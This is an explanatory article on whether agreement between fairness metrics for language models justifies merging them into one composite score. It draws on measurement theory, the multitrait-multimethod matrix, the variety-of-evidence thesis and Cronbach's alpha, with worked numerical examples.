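# Combining several fairness metrics into one score: what agreement between the metrics justifies

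## What do fairness metrics measure, and why combine them?

A fairness metric turns an AI system's behaviour into a number that should express how unequally the system treats or depicts groups of people. Researchers have built dozens of these metrics, often several for the same kind of bias, and the results can conflict. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten metrics of gender bias about occupations on the same ten language models. One of them, WinoBias, presents a sentence with two workers and one pronoun and records whether the model links the pronoun to the worker who fits the gender stereotype. Zero means no tilt, and a positive score means a tilt towards men or towards the stereotype. Mistral Large had the worst WinoBias score, 0.83, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest, 0.00. Another metric, OpinionQA, puts survey questions about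 work to the model. Gemini 3 Flash had the worst score on it, 0.27, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.26, while Mistral Large tied for the second-lowest score of the ten, 0.13.

A company choosing among the ten models would like a single answer. A natural way to get one is to check that several metrics agree and then merge them into a composite score, which is one number computed from all of them. Whether agreement justifies merging them depends on what goes into each metric and on what a correlation between metrics can show.

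### The parts of a metric

Most fairness metrics consist of test items, a way of scoring the system on those items, and a formula that compares the scores of different groups. The test items might be pairs such as "I like Anna" and "I like Adam". The score might be the probability that a sentiment model assigns to "positive", and the formula might subtract one group's average from the other's. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, identified 26 metrics that compare a system's performance across groups, and showed that 22 of them are variants of three general formulas. When the system writes free text, the metric also needs a scorer to convert the text into a number, such as a classifier, a word list or a second language model that acts as judge.

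Reasonable formulas can summarize the same errors differently. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of the items about group A, 10% of those about group B and 25% of those about group C, with equally many items for each. The average difference between pairs of groups is 10 percentage points, the average distance from the overall error rate of 15% is 6.7 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest group is 15 points.

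Some of this variety is easy to miss because of how researchers name metrics. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* that researchers often use one name for both a dataset and the formula that came with it, although other formulas work on the same data.

### The main kinds

Fairness metrics for a classifier, which sorts people or texts into categories, usually compare rates between groups. A selection-rate gap compares how often each group receives the favourable outcome. If a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. Error-rate gaps compare mistakes, such as the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects in each group. Equalized odds requires the tool to accept the same share of qualified people in every group, and the same share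 of unqualified people. Language models can be tested this way too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes an item that lists a person's race, gender, age and education and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The metric compares the model's answers across groups.

Other metrics work on the inside of a language model. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a word or a sentence, and embedding-based metrics ask which embeddings lie close together. A typical item checks whether "engineer" sits closer to "he" than to "she". The best-known example, the Word Embedding Association Test, starts from two sets of group words (say, male and female) and two sets of neutral words (say, career and family). For each group word *a* it computes

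s(a) = average similarity of *a* to the career words − average similarity of *a* to the family words.

The bias score is the average of s over the male words minus its average over the female words, with this difference divided by the standard deviation of s over all the words in both groups. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) advised against embedding-based metrics, partly because their results depend heavily on the choice of words and sentence templates.

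Probability-based metrics use the likelihood that a model assigns to text. CrowS-Pairs consists of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention, such as "My mom spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving" and the same sentence with "dad". The metric hides the shared words one at a time, adds up the log probabilities that the model gives them, and counts how often the stereotypical sentence gets the higher total. For an unbiased model, this should happen in half of the pairs.

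Prompt-based metrics need only the text that a model produces. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2024) compares three of these metrics, called BOLD, HONEST and HolisticBias. In one BOLD prompt, the model has to continue the opening "Jacob Zachar is an American actor whose". HONEST originally counts completions that contain words from a list of hurtful terms, but Zayed and colleagues score all three metrics with a toxicity classifier. For each prompt, they add up how far each subgroup's toxicity is from the average over all subgroups.

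Outsiders who can use a commercial model only through its public interface often cannot see its embeddings or probabilities, so prompts are the practical way to test it. They can also give the model multiple-choice questions as prompts. BBQ, a widely used set of such questions, includes items like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?", where the right answer is that there is not enough information to know. According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result developers report when they release a new commercial model.

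### Correlation across a model panel

To find out whether two metrics agree, researchers run both on a set of models, called the model panel, and calculate how closely the scores move together, called the inter-metric correlation. In the invented scores below, higher numbers mean more bias, and the brackets show each model's rank, with 1 for the least biased.

| Model | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
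|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 (1) | 0.20 (4) | 0.05 (1) |
| 2 | 0.12 (2) | 0.18 (3) | 0.15 (3) |
| 3 | 0.14 (3) | 0.16 (2) | 0.10 (2) |
| 4 | 0.16 (4) | 0.14 (1) | 0.20 (4) |
| 5 | 0.60 (5) | 0.70 (5) | 0.30 (5) |

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, dividing the covariance of two metrics by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. For metrics A and B it is 0.98, which looks like almost perfect agreement.

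Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For A and B the squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is exactly 0. Both metrics rank model 5 worst, but they rank the other four in opposite orders. Pearson's correlation is high only because model 5 lies so far from the rest, and it falls to −1 when model 5 is removed.

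Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of metrics at once. It starts from the sum of each model's ranks over the three metrics, which gives totals of 6, 8, 7, 9 and 15. Complete agreement would give totals of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, while complete disagreement would put them all near their average of 9. W is the sum of the totals' squared distances from that average, divided by the largest possible sum, which here is 50/90, or 0.56. W runs from 0 to 1, and random rankings give 1/m on average for m metrics, so the chance level in this example is one third.

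In all three statistics, each data point is a model. Adding test items makes each model's score more precise, but it does not add a point to the correlation. Zayed and colleagues used about 51,000 HolisticBias prompts on gender, but their correlations are still computed from ten models. Panels tend to be small because, as van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) observe in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, it is far easier to test hundreds of people than hundreds of language models. Small panels can produce high correlations by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 with any fixed order, so two unrelated metrics would reach that level about 4% of the time.

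The models in a study are often related, too. The ten in the study by Zayed and colleagues include three sizes of OPT and three of Pythia. Desai and colleagues used 53 models from 31 families and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families, because models from the same family tend to have similar scores.

### Construct, reliability and validity

Gender bias in a model is a construct, a property that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Van der Wal and colleagues describe a bias metric as an imperfect proxy for bias, much as an IQ test is an imperfect proxy for intelligence. Each choice of proxy involves assumptions. Many gender-bias metrics, for instance, treat gender as binary and so support only narrow conclusions.

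Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. A reliable score would stay about the same on a new sample of test items. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example of an unreliable score. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

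Validity is how far a score reflects the construct it should measure. A score can be perfectly repeatable and still lack validity. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. Better record-keeping would make the arrest data more consistent, but it wouldn't make arrests a more accurate measure of crime. The BBQ question about the gym has a similar weakness, since a model could answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn that a high score on a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

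### The argument for combining metrics

Zayed and colleagues point out that papers proposing ways to reduce bias use different metrics, so readers cannot easily compare their results. If the metrics are uncorrelated, an improvement on one need not mean an improvement on another, and if they are negatively correlated, it could even come with a loss. They therefore argue that correlation between metrics should be a goal, and propose CAIRO, a method that selects prompts to increase it. Their argument has three steps, and each needs assumptions that they state only in part.

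1. Metrics of the same bias should correlate to some degree, though not perfectly, since each measures the bias in its own way. This assumes that the metrics address one construct. It also assumes that the models on the panel differ in that construct by enough to show through random error.
2. The correlation can then serve as a proxy for how accurately each metric captures the bias. This assumes that the bias itself makes the scores move together, and that nothing else the metrics share (a scorer, a style of prompt, the general ability of the models) does so.
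3. Metrics with a high positive correlation can go into a combined assessment that is more reliable than each alone. This assumes that their errors are at least partly independent, so that they cancel, and that the formula for combining them does not distort the result.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Zayed and colleagues attribute the gain in the third step to "several distinct and accurate sources", and the correlation is their evidence that the sources are accurate. If something other than bias produced the correlation, the combined score could be a very steady measurement of that instead. They concede that correlated metrics may still measure the wrong proxy.

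In measurement theory, a "reliable" assessment is one that gives consistent results when repeated, whereas in everyday use the word means that people can trust the assessment, which also requires it to be valid. Averaging fairness metrics can make a score reliable in the technical sense without making it trustworthy.

It is still reasonable to look for agreement between metrics, because metrics that contradict each other cannot all be right about a single property. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) treats contradictory results from metrics of the same bias as a possible sign of poor validity. It is harder to say how much a high correlation proves.

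### Detecting bias, giving its direction and ranking models

The answer also depends on what the score is for. Guey and colleagues distinguish three uses: detection (whether a system shows any bias), direction (which group it favours) and ranking (which of several models is more biased). Even a noisy metric can be used for detection if its scores differ clearly from zero overall. Some metrics cannot be used for direction. The toxicity formula above, for example, adds up distances without their signs, so a model that is more toxic about women can get the same score as one that is equally more toxic about men. Ranking is the hardest use, because random error has to be small compared with the differences between models. Buyers who ask for the model with the best fairness score are asking for a ranking.

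Correlation between metrics is relevant to ranking models but hardly relevant to the other two uses. Suppose one metric gives five models scores from 0.00 to 0.04, and another gives them scores from 0.50 to 0.54, in the same order and with the same spacing. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the first metric indicates almost no bias and the second indicates a great deal. If the second metric's scores ran from −0.54 to −0.50 instead, the correlation would still be 1, but the two metrics would indicate bias in favour of different groups.

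Two metrics can also agree on the direction of a bias but disagree on which model is worst. In the audit by Guey and colleagues, the ten models showed an average tilt towards the male stereotype on both WinoBias (0.27) and OpinionQA (0.19), but the worst model on each was different.

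## What can agreement between metrics show about their validity?

The second step in the argument for combining metrics takes their correlation as evidence that each one measures bias accurately. Psychologists have debated this kind of inference since the 1950s, because intelligence and anxiety, like bias, can't be observed directly. A simple model of what goes into a score shows where the inference can fail.

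### Three components of a score

Split a model's score on a fairness metric into three components:

score = construct + shared systematic error + the metric's own error

The construct here is bias. Shared systematic error is anything else that shifts several metrics in the same direction. For example, the metrics may all use a toxicity classifier that overrates the toxicity of slang. The metric's own error is whatever affects that metric alone. Part of this error is random and would change with a new sample of test items. The rest would persist, such as error caused by an odd choice of sentence templates.

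Suppose that the three components vary independently across the model panel, and let c, s and e be their shares of the variance in each metric's scores, so that c + s + e = 1. Two metrics have only the first two components in common. Their covariance is therefore the variance of the construct plus the variance of the shared error, and dividing by the product of their standard deviations gives

correlation = c + s.

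The correlation between two metrics is c + s, where c is the part due to the bias they both measure and s is the part due to shared error. A correlation of 0.6 could therefore occur when the metrics share no error (c = 0.6, s = 0) or when neither measures bias (c = 0, s = 0.6). Adding more metrics with the same shared error doesn't distinguish these cases, because every new pair also correlates at c + s. Longer tests don't distinguish them either, because reducing the random part of the error raises the correlation but leaves the ratio of c to s unchanged.

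Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a shared influence of this kind in benchmarks of ability. He applied factor analysis, which infers underlying properties from correlations, to scores from a public leaderboard. The dominant factor appeared to reflect the models' size rather than a capability.

Two metrics can also correlate because their definitions overlap. With three groups, as in the earlier example of error rates, the average difference between pairs of groups is always two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest group, because the two smaller differences add up to the largest one. The two metrics therefore correlate perfectly on any panel where the gap varies, but this gives no evidence about bias because it follows from the formulas alone.

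### Why good metrics can disagree

Low correlations are ambiguous too. Random error is the most common reason to expect them, and the attenuation formula gives the size of its effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Random error weakens the observed correlation between two metrics relative to their true correlation, which is the one they would have without that error. Random errors in different metrics are unrelated, so they add nothing to the covariance, but they increase the standard deviations it is divided by. A metric with a reliability of 0.5 has twice the variance it would have without random error. Two such metrics should correlate at about 0.5 at most, even if they measure exactly the same thing, although a small panel can produce a higher figure by chance.

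Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate the true correlation between two metrics from the observed one. If the observed correlation is 0.4, the estimate is 0.8 when both metrics have a reliability of 0.5, but only 0.44 when both have a reliability of 0.9. An observed correlation of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret without the reliabilities, and benchmark papers often lack the information needed to judge random error. Only 16% of the articles reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The correction also removes only random error, not systematic error that the metrics share, so a corrected correlation of 0.8 may still have little to do with bias.

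Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, allowed for this effect when they compared rankings of eight language models. For a given skill or topic, they collected relevant items from many benchmarks and checked whether these ranked the models in the same order as a specialized benchmark did. They also measured how well a small random sample of the specialized benchmark reproduced that benchmark's full ranking, and counted only disagreement beyond that level. Some rankings still differed sharply. Models near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom on text-completion items about religion. Diddee and colleagues traced such reversals to changes in format or scoring, to different ideas of what the skill involves, and to a shift from recalling a concept to applying it.

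The choice of models affects the correlation between metrics as much as the choice of items does. Suppose each metric's random error has a variance of 1. On a varied panel, where the models' true scores have a variance of 4, each metric's reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. On a panel of near-identical models, where the true variance is 0.25, it falls to 0.2. Two metrics of the same construct would correlate at about 0.8 on the varied panel and 0.2 on the uniform one. A researcher who saw only the results from the uniform panel might discard two good metrics.

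An outside influence can also hide a real connection between two metrics. Suppose some models often refuse to answer. Refusals make free-text output less toxic, which looks like less bias, but some multiple-choice tests count them as wrong answers, which looks like more bias. When an influence pushes two metrics in opposite directions, their correlation is c − s, where c is the part due to the real connection and s is the size of the influence's effect. If both are 0.4, the correlation is zero.

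The metrics may also measure different things. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the paper that set out the theory of construct validity, warned that a disappointing correlation between two tests does not show whether the fault lies in either test or in the researchers' idea of the construct.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A single correlation cannot show whether two metrics agree because they measure the same construct or because they share an error. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63. That seemed far too high for two such different qualities, and he attributed it to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression colours every judgement. But he was relying on common sense about how high the correlation ought to be, which is a weak basis for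 a conclusion. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske replaced this reliance on common sense with a design in which researchers measure at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

The design tests for two kinds of evidence. Evidence of convergent validity is a metric's agreement with other measures of the same construct, and evidence of discriminant validity is its weaker correlation with measures of different constructs. The invented matrix below covers gender bias and race bias, each measured by multiple-choice questions and by free text. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between metrics of the same bias are in bold.

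| | Gender, multiple choice | Race, multiple choice | Gender, free text | Race, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Race, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Gender, free text | **0.45** | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
| Race, free text | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.50 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske proposed four checks:

1. Metrics of the same construct should correlate across methods. They do here, at 0.45 for gender and 0.40 for race.
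2. These values should be higher than the correlations between metrics that differ in both construct and method. They are, since both of those correlations are 0.20.
3. They should preferably also be higher than the correlations between different constructs that share a method. They are not. Gender and race bias correlate at 0.60 when multiple-choice questions measure both, and at 0.50 in free text.
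4. The constructs should relate to each other in the same way under every method. This check needs at least three constructs. If age bias were closer to race bias than to gender bias on multiple-choice questions, the same should hold in free text.

The third check fails because the format itself strongly affects the scores. Gender and race bias correlate at 0.60 within the multiple-choice format but only at 0.20 across formats. The difference, 0.40, is an estimate of the format's contribution. If the two formats share no errors and both gender metrics reflect gender bias equally well, 45% of the variance in the multiple-choice gender scores comes from gender bias, 40% from the format and 15% from random error.

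Suppose a researcher has two multiple-choice metrics of gender bias, both with this make-up, and no other data. The metrics would correlate at 0.85, and the researcher could not tell that almost half of this agreement came from the format. The lower correlation of 0.45 between multiple choice and free text is better evidence of validity, because a shared format cannot explain it. Campbell and Fiske argue more generally that agreement between very similar methods demonstrates reliability and agreement between very different methods demonstrates validity, with many cases in between. The three metrics in the study by Zayed and colleagues share a scorer, so agreement between them is closer to demonstrating reliability.

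Metrics that use different methods still need discriminant evidence, because even multiple choice and free text may share an error. Suppose the models' general ability affects all four metrics and adds 0.15 to every correlation across formats. The values in bold rise to 0.60 and 0.55, which looks like better convergent validity, although the metrics measure bias no better than before. But the two comparison values also rise, from 0.20 to 0.35, so the bold values still exceed them by 0.25 and 0.20. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske thought researchers could usually hope only for "relative validity", meaning agreement about one construct beyond what the methods share.

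High correlations with tests of a different trait can be enough to discredit a test. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1936 analysis of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of its subtests, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The scores therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. By the same logic, a set of bias metrics has a serious problem if the metrics correlate more closely with reasoning tests than with one another, even if the correlations among the metrics are fairly high.

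Few of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske found in the psychological literature passed their checks. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78. Scores on a word-association test of the same four traits correlated with the ratings of the matching trait at just 0.10 to 0.16.

The method can only distinguish a construct from the others in the matrix, so a gender-bias metric that passes a comparison with race bias might still fail one with reading comprehension. It also cannot detect an error that affects only one construct, such as an outdated list of "male" and "female" jobs used in both gender metrics. The method also needs many models. With ten independent models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.45 runs from about −0.25 to 0.84, too wide to distinguish it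 from 0.20 or even from zero. With 53 models, the interval still runs from about 0.2 to 0.64. Desai and colleagues, who adapted the approach to AI benchmarks, found that existing benchmarks do not form a complete grid of constructs and methods, so only some of them allow a comparison close to the original design.

### Does independent evidence always confirm more?

The preference for different methods rests on a wider principle that philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis is not always true.

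In their model, an instrument either tracks the truth perfectly or produces random results. Let r be the probability that it tracks the truth, and a the probability that a random instrument gives a positive result. A researcher obtains two positive results, either from one instrument used twice or from two independent instruments. The two instruments provide stronger confirmation only if

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0.

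Suppose the prior probability that a hiring model favours men is 50%. Let r, the probability that an instrument is reliable, and a, the probability that a random instrument gives a positive result, both be 0.2. If the instruments test the hypothesis directly, two positive results from one instrument raise the probability that the model favours men to 88%, while one positive result from each of two instruments raises it to only 84%. A random instrument would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the repeated result is evidence that the instrument is reliable. This benefit of repetition can outweigh the benefit of independence only when r and a are both below one half.

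The result depends on how instruments fail. Claveau (2013) objected in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* that unreliable sources are often systematically biased rather than random. A classifier that mistakes a dialect for hostility will make the same mistake on the next run. If a faulty instrument always gives the same result, a second positive from it adds nothing, and the probability in the example stays at 69%. Positive results from two independent instruments still raise it to 84%, and they give the higher probability for every choice of r and a.

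Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish two ways for evidence to vary: the sources can have different reasons for going wrong, or they can test different aspects of the hypothesis. When they compared fully shared with fully independent sources, different reasons for going wrong always led to stronger confirmation, but testing different aspects did not always do so. If one aspect would almost settle the matter, it can be more useful to have a second source confirm it than to test another. They also found exceptions when sources were only partly independent, and concluded that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's earlier exceptions for partly independent sources come from an inconsistent way of measuring partial independence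 and disappear under a better one. But Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, found exceptions even when comparing one source with two fully independent ones, once they assumed that good sources make occasional errors and that what biased sources report still depends somewhat on the truth.

These models deal with yes-or-no results about one hypothesis, so they are closer to detecting bias in a single system than to ranking a panel of systems. Their main lesson still seems to apply to ranking. Fairness metrics probably fail systematically more often than randomly, and when they do, it matters most that they fail for different reasons. Two metrics that cover different aspects of gender bias but rely on the same judge model offer a less dependable kind of variety, because the judge's errors can affect both. Using a different judge would probably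 strengthen the evidence more than adding another topic.

### The lack of a validated metric

Researchers traditionally assess the convergent validity of a new test by comparing it with an already validated one. Desai and colleagues point out that few, if any, AI benchmarks have been validated, so a new benchmark can only agree with others that may themselves be invalid. The problem also arises outside fairness research. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of how social scientists check measurements made by language models, found that comparison with a "gold standard" was the most common check. Seven of the reviewed papers took their standard from an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, which counts words by category, and five of those seven did not check whether the tool worked for their task.

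Cronbach and Meehl addressed the same circularity in psychology. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing test are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so there is no reason to treat the rating as the standard for judging the test.

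They proposed judging a test by a whole pattern of results, none of which has to be a perfect standard. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly people perform under electric shocks, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains all of these results, but ambition does not. The measures are fallible for different reasons, and an alternative explanation would have to fit the low correlations as well as the high ones.

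A test can become more trustworthy than the standard that first supported it, which Cronbach and Meehl call a bootstraps effect. People first took thermometers seriously because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. But observers agreed better about the mercury than about their sensations, melting points measured with it turned out to be nearly constant, and physicists eventually explained why it expands. Today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch, but those later steps could all have failed. Correlation between fairness metrics is something like the first step, when the mercury agreed with the sense of touch.

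Desai and colleagues apply a version of this reply to AI benchmarks by comparing each one with the whole set that claims to measure the same concept. This avoids relying on a single doubtful standard, but most of the benchmarks can still share an error. For example, a set could contain four multiple-choice metrics of gender bias and one free-text metric, with the same make-up as in the matrix above. The multiple-choice metrics would correlate with each other at 0.85, and the free-text metric would correlate with each of them at 0.45. The free-text metric would look faulty, although it reflects gender bias exactly as well as the others do. Dropping it would remove the only metric without the multiple-choice error.

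Correlations can sometimes set limits on validity. Cronbach and Meehl consider a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a problem-solving task that requires creativity suggests, more tentatively, that at least 36% of the variance reflects creativity. The creative share then lies between 36% and 84%. Someone who defines bias as independent of reasoning ability could use a bias metric's correlation with a reasoning test in the same way. The range would often be wide, but it would be more informative than simply calling the metric "valid".

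All of this requires researchers to state in advance what the construct should and should not correlate with. Cronbach and Meehl call this set of expected relations a nomological network, and Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should draw one up before they build a benchmark. The psychologist Denny Borsboom takes the stricter view that a measure is valid only if the construct exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this demands too much for language models, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning or morality as an inner attribute. Borsboom also objects that networks of relations rarely single out one construct. Freiesleben replies that researchers can build much richer networks for language models than for people, because it is easy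 to run another benchmark on the same model. That is true, but another benchmark adds a variable to the network without adding a model to the panel, so the correlations stay as uncertain as before.

Disagreement about the construct is harder to fix with more data. Among the articles in *Measuring what Matters* that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can validate a test for one and discredit it for the other. Similarly, a researcher who counts every mention of a stereotype as bias will expect different correlations from one who counts only unequal decisions, so the two could look at the same correlation matrix and reasonably disagree about which metrics it validates.

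## How much does averaging several metrics improve a score?

If several metrics measure the same bias, their average should be more reliable than any one of them, a gain that Zayed and colleagues describe as intuitive. The size of the gain depends on how the metrics' errors are related. Averaging largely cancels independent errors but does not remove an error that all the metrics share.

### The error left in an average

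Suppose k metrics measure the same construct on the same scale, so that each score is the construct plus an error. The error includes everything else that affects the score, whether random, specific to one metric or shared between metrics. Let each metric's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two metrics have correlation r, and therefore covariance rσ².

The error of the average is the sum of the k errors divided by k. The variance of that sum consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, or kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which gives

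error variance of the average = σ²[1 + (k − 1)r]/k.

If k metrics each have error variance σ² and the errors of any two have correlation r, the error variance of their average is rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/k. With independent errors (r = 0), this is σ²/k, which falls towards zero as k grows. With positively correlated errors, only the second term shrinks, so the error variance falls towards rσ². If r is 0.5, averaging ten metrics leaves 55% of the original error variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves just over 50%.

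Averaging different metrics can still improve a score more than adding items to one of them, because it also reduces the persistent errors specific to each metric, such as the effect of its sentence templates.

By the same formula, averaging k metrics with correlated errors is as precise as averaging k/[1 + (k − 1)r] metrics with independent errors. That number never exceeds 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on one another.

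A recent test of language models as judges suggests how much correlated errors can reduce the benefit of combining judgments. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected if the errors had been independent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. These judges voted on single items, while fairness metrics score whole models, so the figure of 2.18 may not carry over.

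### What Cronbach's alpha measures

For interchangeable metrics with independent errors, the same reasoning gives the reliability of their average. Let each metric have a variance of 1 and a reliability of ρ. The average keeps the reliable variance ρ, while its error variance falls to (1 − ρ)/k. The reliable share of its variance is then

reliability of the average = kρ/[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. For example, the average of four metrics that each have a reliability of 0.5 would have a reliability of 0.8.

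Two such metrics correlate at exactly ρ, so researchers can use the average inter-metric correlation in its place. The result is the standardized form of Cronbach's alpha, which *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives as

alpha = k × average correlation / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation].

Metrics can have a high alpha without measuring the same thing. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) point out that alpha depends on the average relation between items, not on how the relations are distributed, so a set with enough items could have a high alpha even if the items fall into several unrelated clusters. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical rating scales, repeats a well-known example with three independent dimensions and correlations of 0.30 between items. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with 18. The same review treats values above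 0.90 as suspicious because they often mean that the items are nearly duplicates.

A high alpha also doesn't establish that the metrics measure the right thing. Sijtsma and Pfadt explain that classical test theory counts every systematic influence as part of the "true score", including those nobody intended to measure. Maze puzzles are supposed to test children's ability to plan, but hand-eye coordination and speed also affect the results. If these skills affect every puzzle, they raise alpha just as planning ability does.

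Alpha can also be too low. Sijtsma and Pfadt imagine adding together each adult's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three are almost unrelated, so alpha would be near zero, yet measuring the same adults again would give nearly the same totals. Alpha counts whatever the measures don't share as error, even when it would repeat, so it is a lower bound on reliability. According to *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, alpha is too low by at most a few hundredths when the measures come close to having a single property in common. If the gap were larger, a researcher who used alpha in the attenuation formula would overestimate the true correlation between two metrics.

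Some researchers use alpha to decide which measures of bias to merge. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six models to act as school counsellors and rate students whose descriptions differed only in race and gender, social class or immigrant background. The models answered three questions about each of ten situations, and the team merged the three answers if alpha reached 0.60. They lowered the threshold from the usual 0.70 because ratings on a four-point scale vary little. Six situations met the threshold, and in all of them a higher rating on every question was more favourable to the student. The four that failed included other kinds of question, such as how urgently the school should intervene or whether lack of effort was to blame.

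The descriptions in this study also varied in how strong the student was, with grade averages from 1.9 to 3.8. Even an unbiased model should give stronger students higher ratings on most questions. Alpha calculated from these ratings can therefore be high because the students differ, even if the gaps between groups don't agree from one question to the next.

### Two sets of metrics

An example with two sets of metrics shows how far alpha and validity can diverge. Every metric has a variance of 1, of which 0.4 comes from the construct. In set A, another 0.4 is shared systematic error and 0.2 is independent error. In set B, the remaining 0.6 is independent error. Two metrics correlate at 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 in set A and at 0.4 in set B.

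For three metrics, alpha is (3 × 0.8)/(1 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.92 in set A and (3 × 0.4)/(1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.67 in set B. Only set A meets the usual threshold of 0.70.

The correlation between a score and the construct is the square root of the construct's share of the score's variance. For a single metric in either set, this is √0.4 = 0.63. In the average of three metrics, the construct still contributes 0.4, but the independent error shrinks to a third of its size:

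- Set A: √[0.4/(0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2/3)] = √0.46 = 0.68
- Set B: √[0.4/(0.4 + 0.6/3)] = √0.67 = 0.82

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-metric correlation | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Alpha, three metrics | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with the construct, one metric | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Three metrics | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Ten metrics | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Limit with ever more metrics | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The metrics in set A agree with each other more than those in set B, but they give a less valid composite score. Averaging two metrics from set B gives a validity of 0.76, higher than averaging any number of metrics from set A can give.

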